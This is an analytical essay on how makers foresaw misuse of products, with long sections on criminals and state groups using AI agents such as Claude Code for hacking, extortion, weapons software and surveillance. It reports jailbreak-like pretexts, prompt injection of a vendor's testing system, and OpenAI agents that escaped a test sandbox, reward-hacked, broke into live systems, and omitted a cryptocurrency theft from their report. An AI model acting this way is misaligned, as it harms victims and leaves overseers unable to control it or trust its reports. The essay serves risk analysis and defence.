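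In *AirGuard*, Heinrich, Bittner and Hollick (2022) studied what triggers tracking alerts on an iPhone, then built an Android app that scans for trackers in the background. Tens of thousands of its users contributed data. The researchers judged that Apple's own Android app did not offer convincing protection. Their app existed months before Apple's, so automatic scanning on Android was feasible in 2021. Apple could not add scanning to Google's operating system by itself, but it could have released a better app sooner.

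Dozens of people who say stalkers tracked them with AirTags have sued Apple in a California case that began in December 2022. They argue that the company released a dangerous product with inadequate safeguards. In March 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed most of the claims but let three plaintiffs proceed with theirs, for negligence and product liability. He wrote that Apple might ultimately be right that California law did not require it to do more, but that it was too early to decide.

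### Foresight in the three cases

The answers to the four anticipation questions differ more than the makers' good intentions would suggest.

| Question | Cobalt Strike | Drug-discovery model | AirTag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the maker foresee the kind of use? | Yes, since the tool imitates attackers | No, until the conference invitation | Yes, before launch |
| The users? | Dishonest buyers, more than people who would never buy it | No | Strangers better than partners |
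| The scale? | Apparently not | No, though no attack is known | It published no estimate |
| Did the countermeasure work? | Vetting did not stop piracy; takedowns probably reduced it | There was none | It alerted many iPhone users but left large gaps |

Cobalt Strike's maker understood attackers well but seems to have underestimated how many would misuse its software. In a March 2021 reply to a human-rights organisation, the company wrote that "inevitably it will occasionally be misappropriated" (Cobalt Strike, 2021). That same year, Beacon, the software's payload, appeared in more than a quarter of Mandiant's investigations. Mandiant mostly sees serious break-ins, so this share overstates how common Beacon was across all attacks, but misuse was clearly more than occasional.

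Fortra and Apple foresaw misuse because people at Fortra think about attackers for a living, and anyone designing an item tracker will sooner or later imagine hiding it on a person. The chemists probably knew more about poisons than Apple's engineers knew about stalking, but they did not foresee misuse because nothing in the daily work of finding medicines prompts such thoughts. One invitation was enough to make them consider it, and the experiment that followed took less than a day of computing. Another company could spend very little money to examine how its own product might be misused.

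Acting on the answer takes much more effort. Fortra needed a court order, police in several countries and years of takedown notices. Apple needed the cooperation of its main competitor, and Android users waited more than two years for automatic alerts from their phones. Both companies had designed their first safeguards around people they could already reach, Fortra around its customers and Apple around iPhone users. But most of the abuse of Fortra's software came from thieves who had never applied for a licence, and some of the least protected victims of tracking were not Apple customers.

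## General-purpose AI agents already used for harm

Cobalt Strike and the AirTag each have a fairly narrow purpose, but Claude Code can write and run almost any kind of software. It is an AI agent from the American company Anthropic that works on a programmer's own computer and relies on Anthropic's Claude models. Criminals, spies and weapons engineers have also used it. Most public knowledge of these cases comes from Anthropic, which can examine what customers ask its models to do. This gives it a clearer view of its users than DJI ever had of its pilots, but outsiders have to rely heavily on Anthropic's word.

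### From extortion to espionage

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal organisations' data and extort money from them. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files, whereas ransomware gangs usually lock their victims' files. Claude Code searched for weak points, collected passwords, helped during live break-ins, sorted the stolen files, set ransom amounts based on the victims' finances and wrote the ransom notes. A gang would normally divide this work among several people. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid.

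Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a more ambitious operation. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The company detected the group in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

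The spies told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They built a framework that divided each attack into small technical jobs for several copies of the model. The copies explored networks, found weaknesses, tried out stolen passwords and judged which of the stolen data was valuable. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, though people still chose the targets and decided when to attack and what to take. In one example, the AI worked on a break-in for one to four hours, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

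The group wrote little malware of its own. It relied mostly on free security-testing programs and added its own framework to connect them to Claude. Building such a framework took skill in 2025, but by September 2026 anyone could download frameworks that did much of the same job.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

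### Seven kinds of harm

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The categories are cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which here means secretly training a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says are not typical. They are good evidence of what some users managed to do, but they can't reliably show how many try.

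The cyber cases involve very different people:

- A suspected Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When a security product recognised the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it. The group also stole a complete development kit for a drone's vision system.
- Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations' accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
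- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, had agents search security products for unknown flaws around the clock. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month.
- A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and got inside at least 14. The activist then used stolen records to build a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement by name.

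Defenders normally slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to build new ones. This slows them much less if an AI agent can rebuild a tool whenever defenders detect it. Defenders then have to watch for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly copying a whole mailbox, because behaviour is harder to disguise than a file.

Banning a user may not stop a surveillance system they have already built. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards and writes a dossier on any phone number without requiring a warrant. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the ban did not affect the platform, which runs on local computers with a local AI model.

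Influence operations had a different weakness. AI can supply almost unlimited text, but the operators still need an audience, just as a drone attacker still needs an explosive. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly anyone seems to have read them. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic reached many more people because it had a radio station.

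Anthropic also published five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. It did not name the countries or institutions, or claim that the scientists intended harm. In one case, safeguard classifiers, programs that flag or block requests that look harmful, had limited a researcher to the company's weakest models. Anthropic judged the help was mostly clerical. These cases count as misuse because the users broke the terms of service, regardless of what they intended.

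### Software for weapons

The six conventional-weapons cases most resemble the armed robots and drones of earlier years. In four of them, people used Claude to develop weapons software or specifications. In the other two, they used it to buy goods or gather intelligence.

| Who | What for | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| A cell in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
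| A user in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer | A system to protect ships and submarines from torpedoes | A proposal of more than 200 pages and parts of the software |
| A freelance team in Russia | A swarm of explosive FPV drones that could choose their own targets, including people | Tests in simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| A defence researcher in China | Software for planning how to jam and suppress air defences | Twelve versions, with a scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan |
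| A procurement manager in Moscow | Goods with both civilian and military uses, bought through other countries | Requests to suppliers, tender documents and at least one order described as shipped |
| An intelligence writer in China | Public information about microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings for senior officials and a 23-page report |

The Yemeni cell had the most ambitious plans, including a ballistic missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Its guided rocket combined an open-source autopilot with a phone-class computer, and the cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. One copy of Claude wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Within hours of the failed test firing, the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell fielded a working weapon.

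None of the three products was designed for a rocket like this. Anthropic does not name the autopilot, but its developers presumably had no say in how it was used, just as ArduPilot's developers had none in Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers. The computer's maker had probably lost track of it long before. Only Anthropic could watch the work in progress and stop providing its product. But it could not take back what the cell had already received, and by then the cell had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude.

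The people developing weapons already had expertise and access to hardware, so Claude probably helped more by saving them work than by teaching them new skills. The failed test is weak evidence about how much Claude helped, because rockets built by experienced engineers also fail in testing.

Checking customers would have been difficult. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone team, and eight of them had done only ordinary freelance work. The Moscow buyer's requests for price quotes and supplier lists also looked ordinary one at a time, like a Dubai shop's cash sale of a single camera drone. But unlike the shopkeeper, Anthropic could read the whole series of requests, including briefings in which the buyer explained to a director how the scheme would get around European trade controls.

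Some of this work would be unremarkable elsewhere, since navies need protection from torpedoes and Ukrainian engineers also write software for attack drones. Anthropic's policy prohibits using Claude to design or develop weapons, and the company does not offer Claude in China or Russia. These rules mean it does not have to judge each army's cause, but someone still has to decide whether guidance code is for a rocket or a crop-spraying drone.

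### The study of 832 banned accounts

Judging whether misuse is becoming more serious requires comparing many cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. They summarised each user's actions and matched them to the catalogue, which gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. They also scored each user's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage.

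The share of users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. The number of techniques a typical user tried changed little, with a median of 16. Requests shifted somewhat from building tools and writing deceptive emails toward tasks that implied the user was already inside someone's network.

Most misuse was still preparation. Two-thirds of the users used Claude to help write malware, while only 54 of the 832 used it to move between computers inside a network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

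Technical skill was only weakly related to risk. The risk score includes skill, so Guru and colleagues removed it before comparing the two. They found a correlation of 0.28, which means that differences in skill account for about 8 percent of the differences in the remaining score. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because its framework linked those techniques into whole attacks.

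If this is right, a deployer that looks mainly for expert hackers will miss many of the users it should worry about. But the sample could make the link between skill and risk look weaker than it is. It includes only users who were banned for harmful behavior, and leaving out harmless users tends to weaken such correlations. The most skilled attackers may also be the best at avoiding detection, so the sample may leave out the most dangerous ones.

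The rise from 33 to 56 percent has a similar problem. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. They also write that a growing number of people are using AI for cyber attacks, but their data cannot show this because it covers only a selected subset of banned accounts. The score measures how worrying a case is, not whether an attack succeeded, and the company that wrote the scoring rules also sells the model. I trust the shift towards work inside networks more than the exact percentages, because it matches what Anthropic later found in its individual investigations.

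### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have seen

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. The February 2026 report of the same title found that they typically combined AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that some used several companies' models. Much of this misuse is familiar fraud. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned accounts in the Cambodian city of Poipet that used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams.

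Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first case in which Google believed criminals had used AI to develop an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. The exploit bypassed the second step of a login but still required a valid password. Google inferred AI's role from the code, which had textbook formatting and an invented severity score. The criminals had planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack. Google does not think they used its own model, Gemini, so they probably used another developer's.

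The same report found that attackers mostly use AI as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. They are hard to identify because a question about why a program crashes looks the same whether the program runs payroll or steals passwords.

In March 2026, Microsoft had not yet seen attackers use AI agents on a large scale, because agents were still too unreliable, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft says hackers now use AI across every stage of the attack*. But in its annual security report in October, Microsoft (2026) wrote that agents were "beginning to automate more of the attack lifecycle". In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) described attackers as shifting to autonomous attacks.

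Part of the disagreement therefore comes from timing. OpenAI's October 2025 report came out a month before Anthropic described GTG-1002, and all four companies were reporting on a fast-changing practice. The companies also have different customers. In the study of banned accounts, 80 percent of the users had misused Claude Code, so Anthropic would naturally see more misuse of agents than a company whose customers mostly use a chatbot.

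### AI tools that belong to the victim

In security jargon, intruders "live off the land" when they use programs they find on a victim's computers, and Anthropic reports that criminals now use victims' AI access in the same way. Many companies connect their software to an AI model with an API key, a long password that the AI company also uses to identify whom to bill. ShinyHunters affiliates stole such keys during break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. A thief can sell the keys or use them to run attacks at the owner's expense, and the activity appears to come from the owner.

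An intruder can also turn an AI system against the company that runs it. A Russian-speaking criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then handed over the keys it held. The criminal tried similar attacks on about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but never did.

Android malware called PROMPTSPY uses AI to operate the victim's phone. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and follows the model's instructions about where to tap. Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other resources and found no apps containing the malware in its Play store.

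Checking customers at sign-up does not help in any of these cases, just as Fortra's vetting did not stop people who had pirated Cobalt Strike. An AI company has an advantage over Fortra because it can disable a stolen key immediately, but it first has to notice the theft, and the thief's requests are mixed in with the owner's. Deployers also have to consider people who never log in, because if an agent reads emails, web pages or files from strangers, anyone who can put text in front of it is in effect one of its users.

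### The argument over uplift

The blog post *Anthropic's AI Attack Story* objected that Anthropic's GTG-1002 report contained none of the technical traces, such as web domains and file fingerprints, that security firms usually publish so that others can look for the same attacker. The complaint is fair, because without such traces outsiders could not easily check the link to China or the estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic did publish traces for several of the cyber cases in its September 2026 report. It also pointed out that two months earlier Microsoft had described the Russian group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. That makes the later cases more credible but doesn't settle the doubts about GTG-1002.

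Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it benefits when people take AI attacks seriously. But few companies would want to invent a claim that their product helped a missile programme.

A stronger objection is that AI has only made old methods faster. CyberScoop called this a long-running theme of AI misuse when it covered OpenAI's October 2025 report. Anthropic largely agrees about the methods and says that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique. But it argues that speed and cheap labour change who is worth attacking. If one person can handle dozens of victims at once, small organisations that didn't previously justify a skilled hacker's time become worthwhile targets. Speed also leaves defenders less time to react. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about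 three hours.

I find that reply convincing about labour but less so about skill. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summed up the 2026 report as evidence that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage over lone criminals. But the Chinese undergraduates were hardly unskilled. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The August 2025 report has better examples of unskilled people, such as North Korean workers who got programming jobs under false pretences and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude.

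Nobody knows what any of these people would have achieved without AI. Anthropic estimates the "uplift" they got from it, but it observes only people who had its model, so it has no comparison group. The uplift from AI in general also differs from the uplift from one company's model. The Chinese air-defence researcher ran another model alongside Claude, and a platform for biologists sent a competitor requests that Claude would refuse. AI could therefore help attackers a great deal while a ban by any one company hinders them fairly little. This gives companies a reason to share what they find, which Anthropic says it does, but they still have good reason to close the accounts.

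Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy does not always mean more harm. A deployer that looked only for agents running unattended would miss these break-ins.

### Break-ins that no user intended

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the company was testing how good its models were at hacking, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. While trying to solve the test, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal software server and attacked outside systems.

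Two models took part, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in. In its lessons from the incident, OpenAI calls reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score by means its testers did not intend, a common problem in training and evaluations. It adds that persistence is valuable in an agent but can make such misbehaviour worse. OpenAI also says the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, a company that runs agents without such guardrails, even in a test, takes a considerable risk.

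These were hacking tests, so it is not very surprising that the agents hacked. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes cases that are more worrying for an ordinary deployer. OpenAI's agents were asked to look up public data, but they broke into live systems and copied records that were not public. Another model ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

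Such an incident may look exactly like a criminal attack to the owner of the hacked system, but the difference affects almost everything the deployer does next.

| | Misuse | Harm no user intended |
|---|---|---|
| Where the intent comes from | A person who wants to do harm or breaks the rules | Nobody; the agent takes a harmful route to a legitimate goal |
| What the request looks like | Often suspicious, or disguised | Innocent, because it is |
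| What banning the user achieves | It interrupts the attacker, at least for a while | Nothing, and it punishes an honest customer |
| What needs fixing | Access, customer checks, detection of harmful projects | The agent's training, permissions and connections |

A request for public data shows no signs of malice, so a deployer cannot rely on screening requests. It has to monitor what the agent does and limit what it can reach. These measures also help against malicious users, because an agent that cannot connect to a stranger's server cannot attack it. A company that has to choose where to spend money first therefore has good reason to start with the agent's permissions.

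Some cases are hard to categorize. A user who tells an agent to get some data "whatever it takes" may not intend a break-in but has made one more likely. A criminal might blame the agent for an attack that the criminal ordered. To tell such cases apart, the deployer needs records of both the user's instructions and the agent's actions, and those records may also matter in court. Accidents can also show attackers what is possible. One lesson OpenAI lists is that attackers may adopt groups of autonomous agents like the ones that got loose in its test.

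### What the AI companies anticipated

The companies had foreseen most of these kinds of use. Anthropic trained Claude to refuse harmful requests, and its usage policy prohibits weapons development and covert surveillance. When it described GTG-1002, Anthropic wrote that it had predicted these capabilities would keep developing. It had done less about conventional weapons and launched a new set of classifiers for them only shortly before its September 2026 report. There were also warnings of the unintended break-ins, whether or not anyone understood them at the time. OpenAI's agents had used the internal server to communicate in May and had caused an outage there in early July.

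They were less successful at anticipating who the users would be. Besides the expected state hackers and professional criminals, the users included students, freelancers with ordinary clients, and thieves using an honest customer's key. Anthropic blocks access from countries such as China and Russia, but several people in blocked countries connected through servers elsewhere.

Anthropic had predicted this change but was surprised by its speed, writing in November 2025 that what stood out was "how quickly" attackers had come to use these capabilities at scale. Outsiders cannot judge the scale, because Guru and colleagues give neither the total number of accounts Anthropic banned nor its number of customers.

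The countermeasures partly worked. Anthropic stopped some influence operations before they found an audience, and its safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni cell's requests. But the company usually closed accounts after the users had stolen data or obtained working code. The operator of the biologists' platform regained access within days of a ban.

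## How well misuse was predicted

Anthropic had predicted that attackers would use AI agents but was surprised by how quickly they did. American commanders knew that the Islamic State was interested in drones but were still unprepared when it used them to drop bombs. These cases suggest that someone usually foresees the kind of misuse, though often not the maker, and that almost no one foresees its timing and scale. Testing this hypothesis means comparing what people wrote beforehand with what happened, including warnings about misuse that never occurred.

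A prediction can be right or wrong about the kind of use, the users, the timing and the scale. This section gives less weight to whether countermeasures worked, because most of these forecasters had no product to protect.

### Drone warnings before 2016

*Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016) reviewed 14 years of warnings about terrorists' use of drones. It was published in October 2016, the month the Islamic State's armed drones first killed people. In 2002 Christopher Bolkcom of the Congressional Research Service told a Senate committee that drones and cruise missiles would appeal to terrorists, partly because they were cheap and could be bought in many ways. The same year Louis Mizell, a former US intelligence officer, counted 43 cases in which 14 terrorist groups had threatened, developed or used remote-control delivery systems, though only some of the systems were drones. Eugene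 Miasnikov, a researcher in Moscow, found in 2005 that a payload of a few kilograms could do substantial damage. In 2015 Robert Bunker described future attacks by a single drone, a group of drones and an autonomous swarm.

These analysts correctly predicted the kind of use and the users, in Bolkcom's case 14 years ahead. But as Rassler summarises them, they did not say when attacks would happen or how many there would be, so their predictions are hard to prove wrong and of little help to a company deciding when to act.

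In 2008, Brian Jackson and other researchers at the RAND Corporation called drones a "niche threat", which terrorists would pursue occasionally but which would not replace simpler weapons. The forecast was right for attacks on the United States, which the study was about, because terrorists have carried out no drone bombing campaign there. But it would have misled a drone maker that sold all over the world, because the Islamic State went on to carry out such a campaign in Iraq and Syria.

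Rassler's assessment was out of date within months. He rated an attack with one remote-controlled drone as moderately probable, with low to moderate consequences, citing the short range and small payload of commercial models. The Islamic State got around the small payload by flying many missions. Rassler had allowed for some of this, writing that using several drones would make the threat more serious. He also thought that two small bombs Hezbollah had reportedly dropped from a drone in August 2016 might be the start of a wave "in the months, years and decades ahead", a period so long that the forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong.

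### Two drone forecasts from July 2018

After the Islamic State's drone programme collapsed, Rassler expected armed drones to appear in new regions and in the hands of new groups, with new tactics, targets and weapons. He also expected attackers to use several drones at once, and to use them on land and at sea.

Most of the predicted misuse has happened. In Texas A&M University's *Weaponized commercial drones are creating new challenges for national security efforts* (2026), the security scholar Dan DeBree describes armed commercial drones spreading through warfare and to drug cartels. He also describes drones that can find and attack a target after losing contact with the pilot. The Chinese army has put rifles on walking robots, and Ukraine has used sea drones against Russian warships.

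The list deserves less credit than these correct predictions suggest, because several of the developments had already begun, as Rassler acknowledged. Houthi rebels in Yemen had reportedly killed two Saudi sailors with a sea drone in January 2017, and Mexican authorities had arrested four men with a drone rigged with an explosive that October. The Islamic State had already flown 12 drones over Iraqi troops at once. Extending a trend is a sensible way to forecast, but easier than predicting the first case. Rassler also gave no numbers. His reference to "multiple" drones gave little indication of how many would be used in Ukraine, although he was writing about terrorism, not a war between states.

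In the same month, Stratfor's *When Drones Attack* (2018) predicted that drone attacks would become more common, but that the difficulty of obtaining military munitions or making substitutes would limit them. It also predicted that a terrorist's drone attack in the West would probably cause more panic than damage. The forecast has held up fairly well for Western extremists, since the racist groups that Argentino and colleagues studied had still not armed a drone by 2021. Getting munitions was never much of an obstacle for armies or for groups that had captured military stores.

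### What people feared from AI

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years (by early 2023). They expected AI to let more people attack more targets, more often. They listed 19 kinds of misuse but warned that these were not definitive forecasts and that people would certainly invent others.

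The whole list is public, so anyone can count the misses as well as the hits. By a rough count, about half of the 19 items clearly match well-documented cases. For example, agents have searched for unknown software flaws, set ransoms according to victims' finances and helped a state watch its citizens. There is no equally clear match for others, such as coordinated attacks by swarms of autonomous robots, or crowds of human-like bots that overwhelm a website. Another reader could reasonably count three or four more matches, or three or four fewer.

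The score also depends on how broadly one describes a misuse. The prediction of "more sophisticated automation of hacking" was almost bound to come true. Brundage and colleagues also wrote short fictional stories, which are much more specific, and none is known to have come true as written. In one, a bomb hidden in an ordinary cleaning robot kills a finance minister, and the police trace the robot to a shop where somebody paid cash. A real search, for the buyer of an Islamic State drone, ended in much the same way in Dubai.

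The best-documented attacks by AI agents came in 2025, more than two years after the five-year period ended. This is only a mild error, since the report had called such uses plausible, not certain. In a survey at Black Hat, a security conference, 62 percent of respondents made a bolder prediction, that attackers would use AI within 12 months. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case in February 2018, but the prediction is hard to score because, as they noted, outsiders often cannot tell AI from human labour or simple automation.

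They were partly right about who would misuse AI. They foresaw that authoritarian governments would use it for surveillance. They also thought that some of the most worrying attacks might come from small groups and individuals, but the drone that apparently chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia belonged to an army.

When OpenAI opened access to its language models in June 2020, it had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malware. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it stopped hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse and had underestimated how common the rest would be. It did not say which examples it had failed to anticipate, and it published no rates.

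OpenAI at first expected people to misuse its language model to write long misleading articles, because people had written such articles by hand in past influence operations. It therefore capped the length of the model's output, but a pilot study found that the cap had little effect on how often users broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content might be the greater danger.

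### Forecasts of AI's abilities

The Forecasting Research Institute asks people for numerical forecasts, which are easier to score. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most participants expected it would take until after 2030 for AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on a written test about fixing problems in experiments. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

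Experts in the same study estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched the virologists, which it now has. A year without such an epidemic would hardly test either figure, because even a yearly risk of 1.5 percent means one about every 67 years on average.

Other forecasts overestimated how much AI would help novices. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks and randomly chose which of them could use AI models as well as the internet. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the novices with AI would complete all three core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those without. In fact,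 5.2 percent of those with AI and 6.6 percent of those without completed them, a difference that could be due to chance.

Virologists overestimated most, with a median forecast of 40 percent for the AI group, while superforecasters predicted 16 percent. The groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall, on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Deployers therefore have only weak grounds for preferring either group's forecasts.

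Forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly on written questions than it did, and they overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. These errors are compatible because one test measured what AI could write and the other measured beginners' practical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks as novices with only the internet.

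Hacking happens entirely on computers, so it is probably more like the written test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low. Some forecasters had assumed that AI companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny.

### Scoring the predictions

| Source | Date | Prediction | What followed |
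|---|---|---|---|
| Bolkcom, Mizell, Miasnikov and Bunker, in Rassler | 2002–2015 | Terrorists would find drones attractive as weapons | The Islamic State bombed with them in 2017 |
| RAND, in Rassler | 2008 | An occasional threat to the United States | No terrorist campaign there, but mass use in Iraq and Syria |
| Rassler | October 2016 | Single-drone attacks moderately likely, with limited consequences | Dozens of bombings a month by spring 2017 |
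| Brundage and colleagues | February 2018 | 19 kinds of AI misuse, plausible within five years | About half clearly documented, often later |
| Rassler | July 2018 | New regions, groups and tactics; many drones at once; land and sea drones | Mostly happened |
| Stratfor | July 2018 | More attacks, limited by the supply of munitions | The limit held for Western extremists, not for armies |
| OpenAI | 2020–2022 | Mainly disinformation and malware | A much wider range, including medical spam |
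| Williams and colleagues | Before April 2025 | AI matches top virologists on a test after 2030 | It did so by April 2025 |
| Parry and colleagues | 2025 | 27 percent of novices with AI finish the laboratory tasks | 5.2 percent did |

The last two rows concern abilities, so they have no score for the kind of use or the users.

| Prediction | Kind of use | Users | Timing | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
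| Early drone warnings | Right | Right | None given | None given |
| RAND, 2008 | Right | Right | None given | Right for the United States only |
| Rassler, 2016 | Right | Right | Too vague to score | Too low |
| Brundage and colleagues | About half right so far | Partly right | Somewhat early | None given |
| Rassler, 2018 | Mostly right | Right | None given | Too vague to score |
| Stratfor | Right | Right | None given | Right for the West so far |
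| OpenAI | Partly right | None given | None given | Underestimated some kinds |
| Williams and colleagues | – | – | At least five years too late | Not yet known |
| Parry and colleagues | – | – | – | Far too high |

The hypothesis that forecasters usually predicted the kind of misuse correctly still stands. Most of them never predicted when it would happen, though, so it is wrong to say they usually missed the timing. Of the seven predictions about misuse, only the one by Brundage and colleagues gave a period short enough to check.

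Several results count against the hypothesis. Makers often foresaw the kind of misuse, as Apple, Fortra and the AI companies did. Three of the 26 people who wrote the 2018 report on AI worked at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The makers who seem to have been surprised, such as DJI, ArduPilot's creators and the drug-discovery chemists, worked in fields where the job did not include thinking about attackers.

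OpenAI did its own research and worked with outside experts, but medical spam still did not feature prominently in its risk assessment. This casts doubt on the claim that someone always foresees the kind of misuse. Somebody had surely imagined AI-written spam before 2020, but the same is true of almost any misuse. A fairer test is whether a deployer would have found the misuse in the warnings that people in its field were reading.

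RAND and Stratfor were right about the scale of misuse in the places they wrote about, so scale can sometimes be predicted. The laboratory forecasts were too high and Rassler's 2016 rating was too low, so a deployer can't correct for these errors by assuming that all misuse will come sooner and be bigger than experts say.

### Hindsight and false alarms

Successful warnings are easy to find afterwards. Anyone who knows about the bombing in Mosul can look up what Bolkcom told the Senate, but few people look up testimony about dangers that never materialized. Rassler's 2016 collection is useful because he compiled it before the mass bombing could influence his choices. But it covers drones, which interested him because terrorists were already using them. A similar collection about a technology that terrorists ignored would probably make the forecasters look worse.

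Some of the warnings also relied on events that may never have happened. Rassler left out several cases that earlier lists had included, such as a rumoured al-Qaeda plot to attack world leaders at the 2001 G8 summit, because they had been disproved or the evidence was too thin.

An assessment of how well misuse was predicted must also count predicted misuses that never happened. The clearest candidate is a chemical or radioactive attack by drone on a Western city. In 2013 Iraqi authorities seized toy aircraft in raids on suspected chemical weapons workshops, and in 2016 Britain's prime minister, David Cameron, and other leaders worried publicly that the Islamic State would spread toxic material with drones. CNN headlined its story on Rassler's study "Report warns of ISIS developing drones for chemical attacks", according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Drones Report Featured in CNN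 Article*. In 2018 Rassler wrote more cautiously that such an attack would be hard to carry out. There is no public record of the Islamic State carrying one out in the West.

The warning may still have been right. Islamic State lost much of its ability to make chemical weapons when it lost Mosul, and in 2017 Australian police stopped two brothers who were planning a poison gas attack that did not involve a drone. If a warning leads people to prevent an attack, it will look like a false alarm afterwards.

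Even so, long lists of dangers probably contain many false alarms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, notes that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

To see why the misses matter, suppose customers misuse a product in 12 different ways over five years, and two advisers had each given the maker a list of warnings beforehand.

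| | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 100 | 12 |
| Came true | 10 | 8 |
| False alarms | 90 | 4 |
| Share that came true | 10% | 67% |
| Misuses it left out, of 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Weeks of work per correct warning, at one week per warning | 10 | 1.5 |

Someone who later searches only for correct warnings will find ten from the first adviser and eight from the second, and will conclude that the first was better. But the maker would have spent 100 weeks on the first adviser's long list and 12 on the second's short one. The 88 extra weeks might still be worthwhile if either of the two misuses that only the long list predicted could kill many people, but they would be a waste if both were minor frauds.

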